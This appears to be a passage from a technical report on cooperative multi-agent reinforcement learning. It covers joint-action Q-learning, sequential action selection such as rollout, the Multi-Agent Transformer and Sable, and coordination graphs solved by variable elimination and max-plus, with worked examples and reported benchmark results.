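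The table can also help indirectly. Albrecht and colleagues ran a joint-action learner on their two-robot apple problem, with separate counts for each state. It reached the best joint policy after about 500,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for the independent learners, while central Q-learning was slower than both. They attribute its speed to the learned beliefs, which made the Q-value targets less noisy. The joint-action learner stores 36 values per state, as many as the central learner, so table size cannot fully explain why central Q-learning was slow.

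### Predators, prey and untried joint actions

Claus and Boutilier compared their rules for choosing actions only in repeated games. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, made a similar comparison in a task that unfolds over many steps. Two predators chase two prey on a grid with a few obstacles. Each agent has five actions, so each team has 25 joint actions. An episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. Predators lose 5 points for every step and earn 100 for a capture. The six settings combined three speed conditions (equal speeds, faster predators or faster prey) with limited or unlimited stamina. Atif and colleagues trained the agents for 200,000 episodes on 5×5 and 8×8 grids, with ten random seeds for each main condition.

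One type of team consisted of independent learners. A second type kept a single table of joint values, but each agent scored its own actions by averaging over all its partner's possible actions with equal weights. Atif and colleagues call this central Q-learning, although in this report's terms it is closer to a pair of joint-action learners whose beliefs never change. A third type, which they tried only for predators, used the same kind of table and update, but both agents carried out the best joint action, as in the textbook algorithm.

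The averaging teams did worse than the independent learners, both as predators and as prey. The difference was significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Averaging predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to capture their prey. Part of the loss came from the reward, since the averaging team learned from the sum of its members' rewards, while each independent learner learned from its own. On the small grid with equal speeds, episodes between two teams of independent learners became 3.3 steps longer when Atif and colleagues gave both teams the summed reward. Switching to the joint table added another 4.3 steps.

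Taking the best joint action greatly shortened capture time in only one setting. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, it cut the average from 40.8 steps to 23.7 (42%), and capture time fell for all ten seeds. In the other settings on that grid it helped little or not at all, and in one of them capture took 5.7 steps longer. On the large grid it did not help in any setting during training.

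The two grids differ greatly in how much of the problem the agents had seen:

| | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | about 280,000 | about 11.3 million |
| States visited | nearly all | about half |
| Best-rated action never tried: independent learners | 2–7% of visits | 51–82% of visits |
| Best-rated action never tried: averaging teams | 7–27% of visits | 87–94% of visits |
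| Best-rated action never tried: teams using the best joint action | 14–27% of visits | 80–94% of visits |
| Effect of using the best joint action, compared with averaging | captures 42% faster in one setting | captures 6–15% slower in all six |

An untried joint action can have the highest value in the table because every entry starts at zero and most rewards are negative. Two predators that catch nothing receive −10 between them. With the study's learning rate of 0.25, the first try of a joint action lowers its entry from 0 to about −2.5, ignoring the value of the next state and some extra rewards that guide learning. The untried joint actions stay at 0 and so rank higher. A team that follows the highest entry may therefore have to try most of its 25 joint actions in a state before it uses anything it has learned there. On the large grid, the agents saw about half of the visited states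 only once.

Atif and colleagues suggest this as a plausible reason for the failure on the large grid, but they did not test it directly. Exploration also caused part of the slowdown there. When the trained predators stopped making random moves, the ones using the best joint action were somewhat faster against faster prey than the ones using averaging.

Learning joint values and acting on them are separate steps, and trying too few joint actions harms both. Most of the table then stays at its starting values, and a controller that picks the joint action with the largest entry depends most on those values. In *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?* (2025), De Kock, Pretorius and Shock tested whether the growing number of joint actions rules out a central learner. According to the summary by Atif and colleagues, the central controller found better solutions than independent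 learners when it had plenty of experience, but lost this advantage in larger settings.

### How a tie-breaking rule changed the winner

When several actions share the highest value, a program has to pick one of them. The usual code for independent Q-learning takes the first in the list, while the code that Atif and colleagues wrote for the averaging teams picked at random. On the large grid, this difference determined the result of the comparison.

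With the usual code, episodes were shorter in five of the six settings when independent learners played both sides than when averaging teams did. When both methods broke ties at random, the averaging teams had the shorter episodes in five settings. At equal speed, the independent learners' episodes were 5.5 steps shorter with the usual code, while the averaging teams' were 5.6 steps shorter with random tie-breaking. On the small grid, changing the tie-breaking rule changed capture times by at most 2 steps.

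Coverage explains the difference between the grids. On the large one, most moves were choices among untried actions, which all had the same value. The usual rule breaks such ties by taking the first action in the list, which was a move to the right, so agents using it tended to move the same way. This acted as an unintended convention. It also made the predators' moves more dependent on each other, which an observer could easily mistake for teamwork, although the pairs gained nothing from hunting together.

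In an ordinary check beforehand, trained agents did better than random ones against opponents that moved randomly, on both grids and for all ten seeds. This shows that the agents had learned something, but not how many of their choices depend on what they learned. Atif and colleagues recommend also measuring how often the best-rated action is untried, and using the same tie-breaking rule for all methods.

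Even when both teams use the same method, a short episode can mean good predators or bad prey. On the large grid, the averaging teams' episodes were mostly shorter because the method hurt their prey more than their predators. Atif and colleagues could see this only because they also played the methods against each other.

The study's main limit is that one predator can capture a prey alone, so joint values have less chance to help than they do when an apple needs two robots. Atif and colleagues wrote a version that requires two predators per capture but did not run it. The results also depend on the extra rewards for closing in on prey or getting away from predators. Without those rewards, the gap in episode length between averaging teams and independent learners at equal speed shrank to at most 1.4 steps. More training, however, widened the gap, which had roughly doubled after a million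 episodes on the small grid with three seeds.

### From tables to neural networks

A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, so it does not need to visit all 11.3 million of them. Central control still did worse in early experiments with networks. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) trained teams to surround evaders on a grid, to catch moving food, and to carry a package on two-legged walkers. A central policy did worse than separate policies for each agent, and worse than one shared policy that each agent ran on its own observations, although one of the differences from the shared policy was not significant.

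Gupta and colleagues attributed the result to the growing number of joint observations. The number of joint actions was not the cause, because the central network gave separate probabilities for each agent's actions. The shared policy also had the advantage of learning from every agent's experience.

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) tests a network that does have one output per joint action. In its test environment, STAT, agents choose tasks on a map, travel to them and carry them out. With $m$ tasks, each agent has $m+3$ actions: choosing one of the tasks, moving, working and waiting. If two agents choose the same task, the nearer one gets it and the other loses a time step. A central controller knows all the choices in advance, so it can always avoid this mistake.

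With three agents, the central network had the lowest average number of such conflicts among nine methods in both settings on the larger map, although several others were within the margin of error. It averaged 0.08 contested tasks per decision point with six tasks and 0.12 with twelve, while independent Q-learning averaged 0.29 and 0.21. Their total rewards were much closer, at 199.9 and 195.5 with six tasks and 504.2 and 496.3 with twelve. With twelve tasks, three policy-gradient methods whose agents choose separately earned more than the central network, about 513.

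Losing a time step evidently has little effect on reward in STAT. When Cardei and colleagues trained three other methods with an explicit penalty for conflicts, conflicts fell by 4% to 22%, but the reward for the task itself changed by less than 0.4%.

The speed of training changed much more. The table compares the central network with a factorised one, which also controls the whole team but does not list every joint action:

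| Agents, tasks and map | Joint actions | Central network, steps per second | Central network, hours of training | Factorised network, steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 6 tasks, 5×3 | 729 | 305 | 1.87 | 651 |
| 3 agents, 6 tasks, 10×6 | 729 | 327 | 1.84 | 699 |
| 3 agents, 12 tasks, 10×6 | 3,375 | 164 | 3.45 | 709 |
| 5 agents, 12 tasks, 10×6 | 759,375 | not feasible | not feasible | 556 |

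Only the number of tasks changes between the second and third rows. The number of joint actions rises by a factor of 4.6, and the central network's speed halves. The factorised network does not slow down, so the longer task list itself does not explain the central network's slowdown.

The time per step rises from 3.1 to 6.1 milliseconds, or by about 1.1 microseconds for each added joint action. If it kept rising at that rate, a rough guess from only two measurements, one step with five agents and twelve tasks would take about 0.9 seconds, and the two million training steps would take 20 days. The factorised network finished the same number of steps in 1.09 hours.

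## Choosing the joint action one agent at a time

With five agents and twelve tasks, the central network in STAT would have needed 759,375 outputs, one for each joint action. A controller can avoid listing every joint action by choosing an action for one agent at a time, taking its earlier choices into account when it makes later ones. For ten agents with five actions each, it makes ten choices among five options instead of one choice among 9,765,625. The controller makes these choices in order, but the agents still act at the same time.

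### The chain rule and the intermediate states

Suppose that a policy gives each joint action a probability $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$. The chain rule of probability splits this into one factor per agent:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The rule holds for every joint policy, however the agents' actions depend on each other. For example, suppose the two robots are midway between two apples that each require both robots, and the policy sends both robots left half the time and both right the other half. Robot 1's factor gives each direction a probability of one half, and robot 2's factor gives a probability of 1 to the direction chosen for robot 1. A policy that chooses each agent's action independently cannot represent this dependence.

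The decision process can be split in the same way. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas (2019), inserts intermediate states between $s$ and the next state. The controller chooses $a_1$ and moves to the state $(s, a_1)$, then chooses $a_2$ and moves to $(s, a_1, a_2)$, and so on. After the last choice, the agents carry out the joint action, the team receives its reward, and the environment moves to the next state. The intermediate steps give no reward and take no time, so discounting applies once per real time step. Every policy for the new process corresponds to a policy for the old one with the same return, so the two problems are equivalent.

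The new process also has Q-values. Let $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_i)$ be the best return that the team can still reach after the first $i$ choices. Then $Q_n$ is the ordinary $Q^*(s, \mathbf{a})$, and for the earlier choices

$$Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_i) = \max_{a_{i+1}} Q_{i+1}(s, a_1, \dots, a_{i+1}).$$

A controller that has these values finds the best joint action by choosing the action with the largest value at each step. For ten agents with five actions each, it compares 50 values.

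The difficulty is obtaining the values. A table needs an entry for every partial joint action, so ten agents need $5 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^{10} = 12{,}207{,}030$ entries per state. This is a quarter more than the 9,765,625 entries of the ordinary table, because the last agent's entries alone cover every joint action. If only one joint action is rewarded, finding it takes as many tries as before, since no choice earns anything until all ten are right. The sequence of decisions is also $n$ times longer. With ten agents, an episode of 100 time steps becomes 1,000 decisions, and the learner has to trace each reward back through them.

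The gain comes from a neural network that generalises across partial joint actions. It takes the state and the choices so far as input and needs only five outputs. With 128 units in the last hidden layer, the output layer has 645 parameters instead of 1.26 billion. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025), in *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, accept more states in exchange for fewer actions because, in practice, deep reinforcement learning has handled many states much better than many actions. Like any network of modest size, this one still has to learn some pattern in the values.

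DeepMind's AlphaStar was an early large-scale example. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II, where one player commands a whole army and has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Its network built each action in sequence, choosing the type of action, then the units to carry it out, then the target. These were parts of one player's command rather than separate agents' actions, but choosing them one at a time likewise avoids comparing every combination.

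### Multiagent rollout

Bertsekas's own use of the intermediate states needs no training. It starts from a base policy, which can be any simple rule for the team, and improves on it by simulation. Standard rollout simulates every joint action in the current state, assumes that the team follows the base policy afterwards, and carries out the joint action with the best result. Multiagent rollout does this for one agent at a time:

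1. It tries each of agent 1's actions in simulation, while all the other agents take their base actions. It keeps the best one.
2. It tries each of agent 2's actions, with agent 1's new action held fixed and agents 3 to $n$ on their base actions. Again it keeps the best.
3. It continues in this way to agent $n$, and the team then carries out the new joint action.

For $n$ agents with $k$ actions each, choosing actions one agent at a time reduces the number of evaluations from $k^n$ to $k \times n$, or from 9,765,625 to 50 for ten agents with five actions. If the environment is random, each evaluation is an average over several simulated runs.

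The method never does worse than the base policy. For two agents, let $Q_\mu(s, a_1, a_2)$ be the return from a joint action followed by the base policy $\mu$, and let $a_1'$ and $a_2'$ be the new choices. Then

$$Q_\mu(s, a_1', a_2') \;\ge\; Q_\mu(s, a_1', \mu_2(s)) \;\ge\; Q_\mu(s, \mu_1(s), \mu_2(s)) = V_\mu(s).$$

The right inequality holds because agent 1 could have kept its base action, and the left one holds because agent 2 could have kept its own. So improving the actions at one step is at least as good as following the base policy throughout. Bertsekas works backwards from the last step to the first to extend this result to a team that uses rollout at every step.

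Bertsekas gives an example of two spiders on a line, hunting two stationary flies. The base policy sends each spider to the nearest fly, so both may chase the same one. Simulating spider 1's moves in rollout shows that spider 2 will reach that fly first, and that spider 1 saves time by going to the other fly, even if it is further away. The team then catches both flies as fast as possible. In sample computations with more spiders and a moving fly on a grid, multiagent rollout did about as well as standard rollout, and both did much better than the base policy, though he gives no figures. *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (2022) notes that nobody knows in general whether the standard version is better, even though it requires far more computation.

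The guarantee depends on each agent knowing the choices of the agents before it. Suppose that two agents each choose 0 or 1, and that the team's cost is 0 if they differ, 1 if both choose 0, and 2 if both choose 1. Under the base policy, both choose 0. If each agent improves its own action while assuming that the other will stay at 0, both switch to 1 and the cost doubles. If agent 2 learns of agent 1's switch before choosing, it stays at 0 and the cost falls to 0. Agents that run the method themselves therefore need the full state, an agreed order, and a message from each agent to those after it. *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (2020) extends the method to partial observations.

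### Where one-at-a-time improvement stops

Bertsekas also pointed out that multiagent rollout cannot improve a base policy that is already agent-by-agent optimal, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its part alone. Standard rollout can still improve such a policy. Economists and control theorists have studied these solutions since the 1950s under the name person-by-person optimality.

In the climbing game, the highest payoff is 11, when both agents play A, but the base policy here is for both to play B, which yields 7. When agent 2 plays B, agent 1's actions A, B and C yield −30, 7 and 6, so agent 1 keeps B. When agent 1 plays B, agent 2's actions A, B and C yield −30, 7 and 0, so agent 2 also keeps B. These six evaluations leave the policy unchanged, whereas standard rollout would have evaluated all nine joint actions and found the payoff of 11.

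The controller can also find it using exact sequential values. Agent 1's A is worth 11 because the team gets 11 if agent 2 then gives the best reply. B is worth 7 and C is worth 6. The controller chooses A for agent 1 and then, given that choice, A for agent 2. Rollout gets the first choice wrong because it assumes agent 2 will stay at B when it values agent 1's actions.

These sequential values for agent 1 equal Claus and Boutilier's optimistic MaxQ scores, but the controller avoids the mismatches that MaxQ caused in the penalty game. Whether it picks A or C for agent 1, it then picks the matching action for agent 2 and earns 10.

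Repeating the rollout doesn't remove the limit. If each new policy becomes the base policy for the next round, the procedure is a form of policy iteration. Bertsekas proved that it reaches an agent-by-agent optimum after finitely many rounds, provided that each agent keeps its current action when there is a tie. Which optimum it reaches can depend on the starting point and the order of the agents. If the climbing game starts with agent 1 on A and agent 2 on C, the reward is 0. If agent 2 goes first, it switches to A and the team gets 11. If agent 1 goes first, it switches to C, agent 2 then switches to B, and agent 1 switches to B in the next round. The team then gets 7, and neither agent can improve on that by switching alone.

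For some problems, every agent-by-agent optimum is a true optimum, for instance when the cost is a smooth, strictly convex function of the agents' actions. Bertsekas also speculates that a base policy simple enough for rollout is unlikely to be an agent-by-agent optimum. A team that has reached a poor agent-by-agent optimum may have to change several agents' actions together to escape it, and he knows of no general method that is guaranteed to work.

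### The advantage decomposition and the Multi-Agent Transformer

Rollout simulates afresh at every time step. A trained network can instead learn which action suits each agent, given the choices already made. The theory behind the best-known methods of this kind uses advantages. The advantage of a joint action is $Q_\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) - V_\pi(s)$, the amount by which it beats the current policy's average. Now let $Q_\pi(s, a_1, \dots, a_i)$ be the expected return if the first $i$ agents take the given actions and the rest follow the current policy. Agent $i$'s own advantage is the change that its action makes:

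$$A_i = Q_\pi(s, a_1, \dots, a_i) - Q_\pi(s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Adding up all the $A_i$ cancels every term in between, so the sum is exactly the advantage of the joint action. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) conclude from this identity that if each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action is better than the current average. The number of actions searched is only the sum of the agents' action counts.

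Choosing an action with a positive advantage for each agent in turn can still lead to a joint action that is far from the best. If both agents in the climbing game play at random, the average reward is −3.4. Choosing C for agent 1 raises the expected reward to 3.7, and then choosing B for agent 2 raises it to 6, so both advantages are positive. The best reward, 11, requires both agents to choose A. But choosing A for agent 1 lowers the expected reward to −6.3, so a controller that requires a positive advantage at each step rejects it. This can change during training, because agent 2's policy may depend on agent 1's choice. If agent 2 learns to choose A when agent 1 does, while agent 1 still occasionally tries A, then A becomes agent 1's best action. Agents that choose separately cannot learn this, because agent 2 cannot base its action on agent 1's choice.

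Wen and colleagues built the Multi-Agent Transformer on this identity. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, which produce text one piece at a time. In the Multi-Agent Transformer, an encoder reads all the agents' observations, and a decoder produces the actions one by one, using the earlier actions as input. During training, the recorded actions are already available, so the network can process all the agents in parallel, but when the team acts, the network has to generate the actions one after another. Wen and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

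They tested it on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a team of units fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. To see what the decoder contributes, they also trained a variant that keeps the encoder but lets each agent choose separately. The full version won more often on 10 of 15 maps, by 1.9 to 13.1 percentage points, and both versions won every game on the other five. The largest gap came on a map with 25 identical marines, where the full version won every game and the variant won 86.9%. Sequential choice evidently helps on these maps, but teams that choose separately already win most of their games.

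In *JointPPO*, Liu and Liu (2024) argue that the Multi-Agent Transformer doesn't follow its own theory. The theorem calls for updating each agent by its own advantage $A_i$, but the training loss uses the advantage of the whole joint action for every agent. JointPPO instead treats the team as one agent. It multiplies the conditional probabilities into one probability for the joint action and applies PPO to that. In Liu and Liu's tests, JointPPO won more often than the Multi-Agent Transformer on seven of nine StarCraft maps. On the map with 27 marines against 30, for example, its win rate was 100%, compared with 95.6% for the Multi-Agent Transformer. The Multi-Agent Transformer was ahead on the other two maps, by about 4 and 5 percentage points.

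### A supervisor that assigns actions

Aso-Mollar and Onaindia implement the intermediate states more literally. A single agent, called the supervisor, sees the state and a list of the actions assigned so far, then assigns an action to the next agent. Once every agent has an action, they carry out the joint action, and the supervisor receives the sum of their rewards. With six agents and five actions each, the supervisor chooses among 5 actions at each step instead of among 15,625 joint actions. The supervisor can be an ordinary feed-forward network trained with PPO.

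The experiments test the supervisor on three kinds of task: agents have to pass each other in a narrow corridor, cars must cross a junction where each collision loses 10 points, and a team fights an opposing team. The best possible scores are 5 for the corridor, slightly below 0 for the junction and 0 for combat.

| Task | Agents | Best of 100 runs | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 | 5 | 2.6 |
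| Corridor | 4 | 5 | −5.0 |
| Junction | 4 | −0.3 | −1,860 |
| Junction | 10 | −0.9 | −2,798 |
| Combat | 5 | 0 | −10.3 |
| Combat | 7 | 0 | −15.7 |

The average results are poor, especially at the junction. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia emphasise that the best run reached the optimum in every task, but the averages are a better guide to what the supervisor learned. They suspect that their method favours agents that act independently, which would be a serious weakness in a method for coordination. The long sequences may also contribute to the poor averages. The best run with ten cars took 920 assignments for 92 time steps.

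They left a comparison with ordinary joint-action methods to future work. The comparison would have been feasible at the junction, where a car can only drive on or brake, so even ten cars have at most 1,024 joint actions. Without it, the poor averages could be due to the sequential choice, the network or the difficulty of the task.

### From ten agents to a thousand

The Multi-Agent Transformer avoids the exponential number of joint actions, but its memory use becomes a problem in large teams because it relates every agent to every other. Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this mechanism with retention, which passes a fixed-size summary from one agent to the next. Their system, Sable, also carries the summary from one time step to the next, so it can use what the agents observed earlier in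 the episode, while the Multi-Agent Transformer uses only the current observations.

Mahjoub and colleagues compared Sable with three to five other methods on each of 45 tasks, using ten training runs per method. Sable performed best on 34 tasks. The table shows some of the average returns. MAPPO and IPPO both use PPO to train agents that choose their actions separately, but only MAPPO gives the agents shared information during training.

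| Task | Agents | Sable | Multi-Agent Transformer | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple problem, 15×15 grid, 5 apples | 3 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Apple problem, 15×15 grid, 5 apples | 4 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Warehouse robots, smallest warehouse | 4 | 32.8 | 25.7 | 17.4 | 10.5 |
| Connecting points on a 10×10 grid | 10 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Connecting points on a 15×15 grid | 23 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

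In the last two rows, the Multi-Agent Transformer did worse than agents that chose separately, so choosing in sequence does not guarantee better coordination. Sable also chooses in sequence, so its lead over the Multi-Agent Transformer must come from something else, such as its memory of past observations. Smaller differences in network design explain only part of the lead. When Mahjoub and colleagues gave the Multi-Agent Transformer two of Sable's components, it improved somewhat on the warehouse tasks but stayed well behind Sable.

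Sable did poorly on simulated robots whose joints are treated as separate agents. On a humanoid, it scored 2,201, while MASAC, which reuses old experience, scored 4,182. Mahjoub and colleagues point out that methods that reuse experience made about 15 times as many network updates from the same amount of experience.

The tests with very large teams used a simple task designed for them, in which the agents' positions must together match a repeating pattern. With 1,024 agents, the Multi-Agent Transformer needed more memory than the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes. Sable's memory use grew only in proportion to the number of agents, and 40% to 50% of its agents found their correct positions. IPPO used about as little memory as Sable, but its results worsened during training. At 512 agents, Sable processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as the Multi-Agent Transformer.

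Sable still makes one choice after another, so the number of choices per time step grows with the size of the team. *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (2026) presents policies that generate actions in a single step, but tests them with at most 20 agents.

### Whether the order matters

The chain rule holds for any order of the agents, so every order can represent the best joint policy. The order can only affect how easily a network learns that policy. Ten agents have $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders, too many to try every one.

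In *PMAT*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a second network to find a good order for the agents to choose in. It scores each agent based on its observations, and agents with higher scores tend to choose earlier. In a football example, the player with a clear view of the goal chooses first and decides to shoot, and then the player with the ball decides to pass to him. In Hu and colleagues' tests, adding the learned order to the Multi-Agent Transformer raised its win rate from 75.0% to 85.0% on MMM2, a StarCraft map with ten units of different types. On a map with ten identical units, the win rate rose only from 97.5% to 99.4%. A random order made the results vary more from run to run on some tasks.

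Liu and Liu found that the order of the agents made almost no difference on the same map, MMM2. They trained JointPPO with an order based on unit types, the reverse of that order, a random order and a learned order. The learned order sped up training slightly, but all four led to similar final win rates.

The results for MMM2 differ more between papers than between methods:

| Win rates on MMM2 | MAPPO | Multi-Agent Transformer | New method |
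|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 81.8% | 93.8% | – |
| Liu and Liu | 89.1% | 88.4% | 97.2% (JointPPO) |
| Hu and colleagues | 58.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% (PMAT) |

Hu and colleagues' improved version won less often than the original did in Wen and colleagues' tests, so the 10-point gain that Hu and colleagues report is weak evidence that a learned order would help a well-tuned system.

There is also no agreement on which agents should go first. *MASTARS* (2026), which generates artificial trajectories for a team one agent at a time, addresses the concern that an agent with a strong influence on the others limits their options if it goes too early. The agents with the most left to plan go last, so that they can adapt to the rest. When agents have to divide tasks among themselves, the order need not be set beforehand. *Multi-Action Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2025)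 picks an agent and a task together at each step and then removes both from the list, so no two agents get the same task.

Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, argue that a better order would not solve the underlying problem. They describe a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The team's reward is 100 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, -100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A, and 0 if agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B. Early in training, agent 2 still chooses at random, so agent 1's average reward is 0 for B and 0.5 for A. One bad result can make agent 1 avoid B before agent 2 has learned to respond with B. The team then settles on both agents choosing A, an agent-by-agent optimum with a reward of 1.

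Their own system, CMAT, drops the order. A network first computes a shared plan in the form of a list of numbers, $c$, and then chooses all the actions at the same time, each based on the observations and on $c$:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \pi_c(c \mid s) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s, c).$$

For the two robots between the apples, $c$ could stand for "left" or "right", and both robots would then go the same way without either choosing first. Zhao and colleagues report that CMAT outperforms the Multi-Agent Transformer and other sequential methods on StarCraft, simulated robots and football. They do not claim that it is guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

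## Searching the joint actions without listing them

A controller that chooses for one agent at a time either needs learned values for partial joint actions or risks stopping at an agent-by-agent optimum. It can often avoid both if it knows how the team's value splits into parts. The number of joint actions is then a poor measure of how hard the problem is. Some problems with more than $10^{13}$ joint actions can be solved exactly in milliseconds, while others of the same size have no known fast method.

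### Coordination graphs

Agents in a large team usually depend directly on only a few of the others. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) gives the example of a section manager in a warehouse. What she should stock depends on the sales manager's prices and special offers. The customer support team matters to her only indirectly, because it may affect what the sales manager does.

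A coordination graph has one node for each agent and a link between two agents if some part of the team's value depends on both their actions. Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, showed how a team can use this graph to find its best joint action. In their example, four agents have a value with four parts:

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4).$$

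The links form a square, with agents 1 and 4 at opposite corners. Suppose that each agent can go left (L) or right (R), and that the parts have these values:

| The two actions, in the order above | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $Q_3$ | $Q_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| L, R | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| R, L | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| R, R | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The method, variable elimination, removes one agent at a time. Agent 4 appears only in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$, so its best action depends only on what agents 2 and 3 do. The controller works out the best reply to each of their four combinations and stores its value in a new function, $e_4(a_2,a_3) = \max_{a_4}\left[Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)\right]$:

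| Agents 2 and 3 | Value if agent 4 goes left | Value if agent 4 goes right | $e_4$ | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 3 | 5 | 5 | R |
| L, R | 1 | 9 | 9 | R |
| R, L | 5 | 1 | 5 | L |
| R, R | 3 | 5 | 5 | R |

With agent 4 eliminated, $e_4$ replaces $Q_2$ and $Q_4$. The next step is to eliminate agent 3, whose best action depends on the actions of agents 1 and 2. The function $e_3(a_1,a_2) = \max_{a_3}\left[Q_3(a_1,a_3) + e_4(a_2,a_3)\right]$ equals 11 for (L, L), 7 for (L, R), 11 for (R, L) and 11 for (R, R). Agent 3's best action is R in the first two cases and L in the other two. Eliminating agent 2 in the same way leaves a function of agent 1's action alone, which equals 15 for L and 14 for R.

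The best total is therefore 15, and a backward pass recovers the actions that earn it. Agent 1 goes left. Agent 2's best reply to that is left, agent 3's best reply to (L, L) is right, and agent 4's best reply to agents 2 and 3 playing (L, R) is right. The joint action (L, L, R, R) earns $4+5+2+4=15$.

The joint action (R, R, L, L) earns 14, and changing any one agent's action lowers this to 10 or 6. Multiagent rollout would stay there, since all four agents have to change to reach 15. Elimination finds the joint action that earns 15 because it works out agent 4's best action for every combination of actions that agents 2 and 3 might choose.

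### What elimination costs

When each agent has two actions, elimination takes 22 evaluations, more than the 16 needed to try every joint action. With five actions each, it takes 280, compared with 625 joint actions. The advantage grows quickly with the size of the team. In a ring of 20 agents, where each affects only its two neighbours, removing an agent usually means trying its five actions against the 25 combinations of two other agents' actions, or 125 evaluations. The first 18 removals take 125 evaluations each, and the last two take 25 and 5, for a total of 2,280. The ring has $5^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, joint actions. At one microsecond per evaluation, elimination takes about two milliseconds, while trying every joint action would take about three years.

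The number of evaluations depends on how many neighbours an agent has when the controller removes it, counting links added by earlier removals. The largest such number of neighbours is the induced width of the graph, $w$. If every agent has $k$ actions, each removal takes at most $k^{w+1}$ evaluations, so the total grows exponentially with the width but only linearly with the number of agents. The ring has a width of 2 whatever its size. A square grid of 100 agents has a width of 10 if the controller works through it row by row. It needs up to 49 million evaluations per agent, which would take about 80 minutes in all at the same speed.

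The order of removal matters too. In a star, where 19 agents are each linked only to a central agent, removing the outer agents first takes 480 evaluations. Removing the central agent first creates a function of all 19 others, which is no better than listing every joint action. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but simple rules of thumb often give a good one.

The same procedure can run without a central machine. Each agent needs to observe only the state variables that affect its own part of the value, and to exchange messages with the agents involved in its removal.

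### Getting the parts of the value

The procedure assumes the value is already written as a sum of small parts. Rewards often have this form, but long-term values usually don't, because effects spread through the team over time. Guestrin, Koller and Parr therefore approximate the long-term value as a weighted sum of simple functions, each depending on a few state variables. They find the weights by linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints.

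The obvious version of that program has one constraint for every pair of a state and a joint action, which is impractical for a large team. But each constraint requires a sum of the same form to be at most zero, so they all hold exactly when the largest sum is at most zero, and elimination can find the largest sum. Guestrin, Koller and Parr turn the intermediate results of elimination, the entries of functions like $e_4$, into extra variables of the program. Its size then depends on the structure of the graph instead of the number of joint actions. They report better results than earlier methods in which agents share rewards or values with their neighbours, but the approximation is not guaranteed to be good in general.

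This method needs a model of the environment. Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr extended the idea to Q-learning, where each agent $j$ keeps its own function $Q_j$ with its own weights $w_j$. After each step, the team computes one common error,

$$\Delta = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} \sum_j Q_j(s',\mathbf{a}') - \sum_j Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}),$$

and each agent changes $w_j$ by $\alpha \Delta \nabla_{w_j} Q_j(s,\mathbf{a})$. The maximum over joint actions, which was the slow step in ordinary central Q-learning, now comes from elimination. The rest of the update is local, so one agent can use a neural network and another a table. As with most Q-learning that relies on function approximation, there is no proof that it converges.

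In both cases, elimination finds the best joint action for the approximate value, but that action may not be the best for the true value if the graph lacks an important link.

### Dense graphs and message passing

Limiting each part to two agents doesn't make the problem easy. Suppose each country on a map is an agent that chooses one of three colours, and the team earns one point for each pair of neighbours with different colours. The team can earn every point only if three colours are enough to colour the map without matching neighbours, and deciding whether they are is an NP-complete problem. A fast method for maximising any sum of pairwise payoffs would therefore solve all NP-complete problems quickly, and computer scientists generally believe no such method exists. If every agent is linked to every other, elimination takes as much computation as trying all joint actions.

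A common approximation is max-plus, in which linked agents repeatedly send each other messages. Write $f_{ij}$ for the payoff that agents $i$ and $j$ share. Agent $i$'s message to agent $j$ contains one number for each action that $j$ might take:

$$m_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big[f_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_{l \ne j} m_{li}(a_i)\Big].$$

The sum runs over $i$'s other neighbours. The message measures how well $i$ and the agents on $i$'s side of the graph could do for each action $j$ could take. After some rounds, every agent adds up its incoming messages and takes the action with the highest total.

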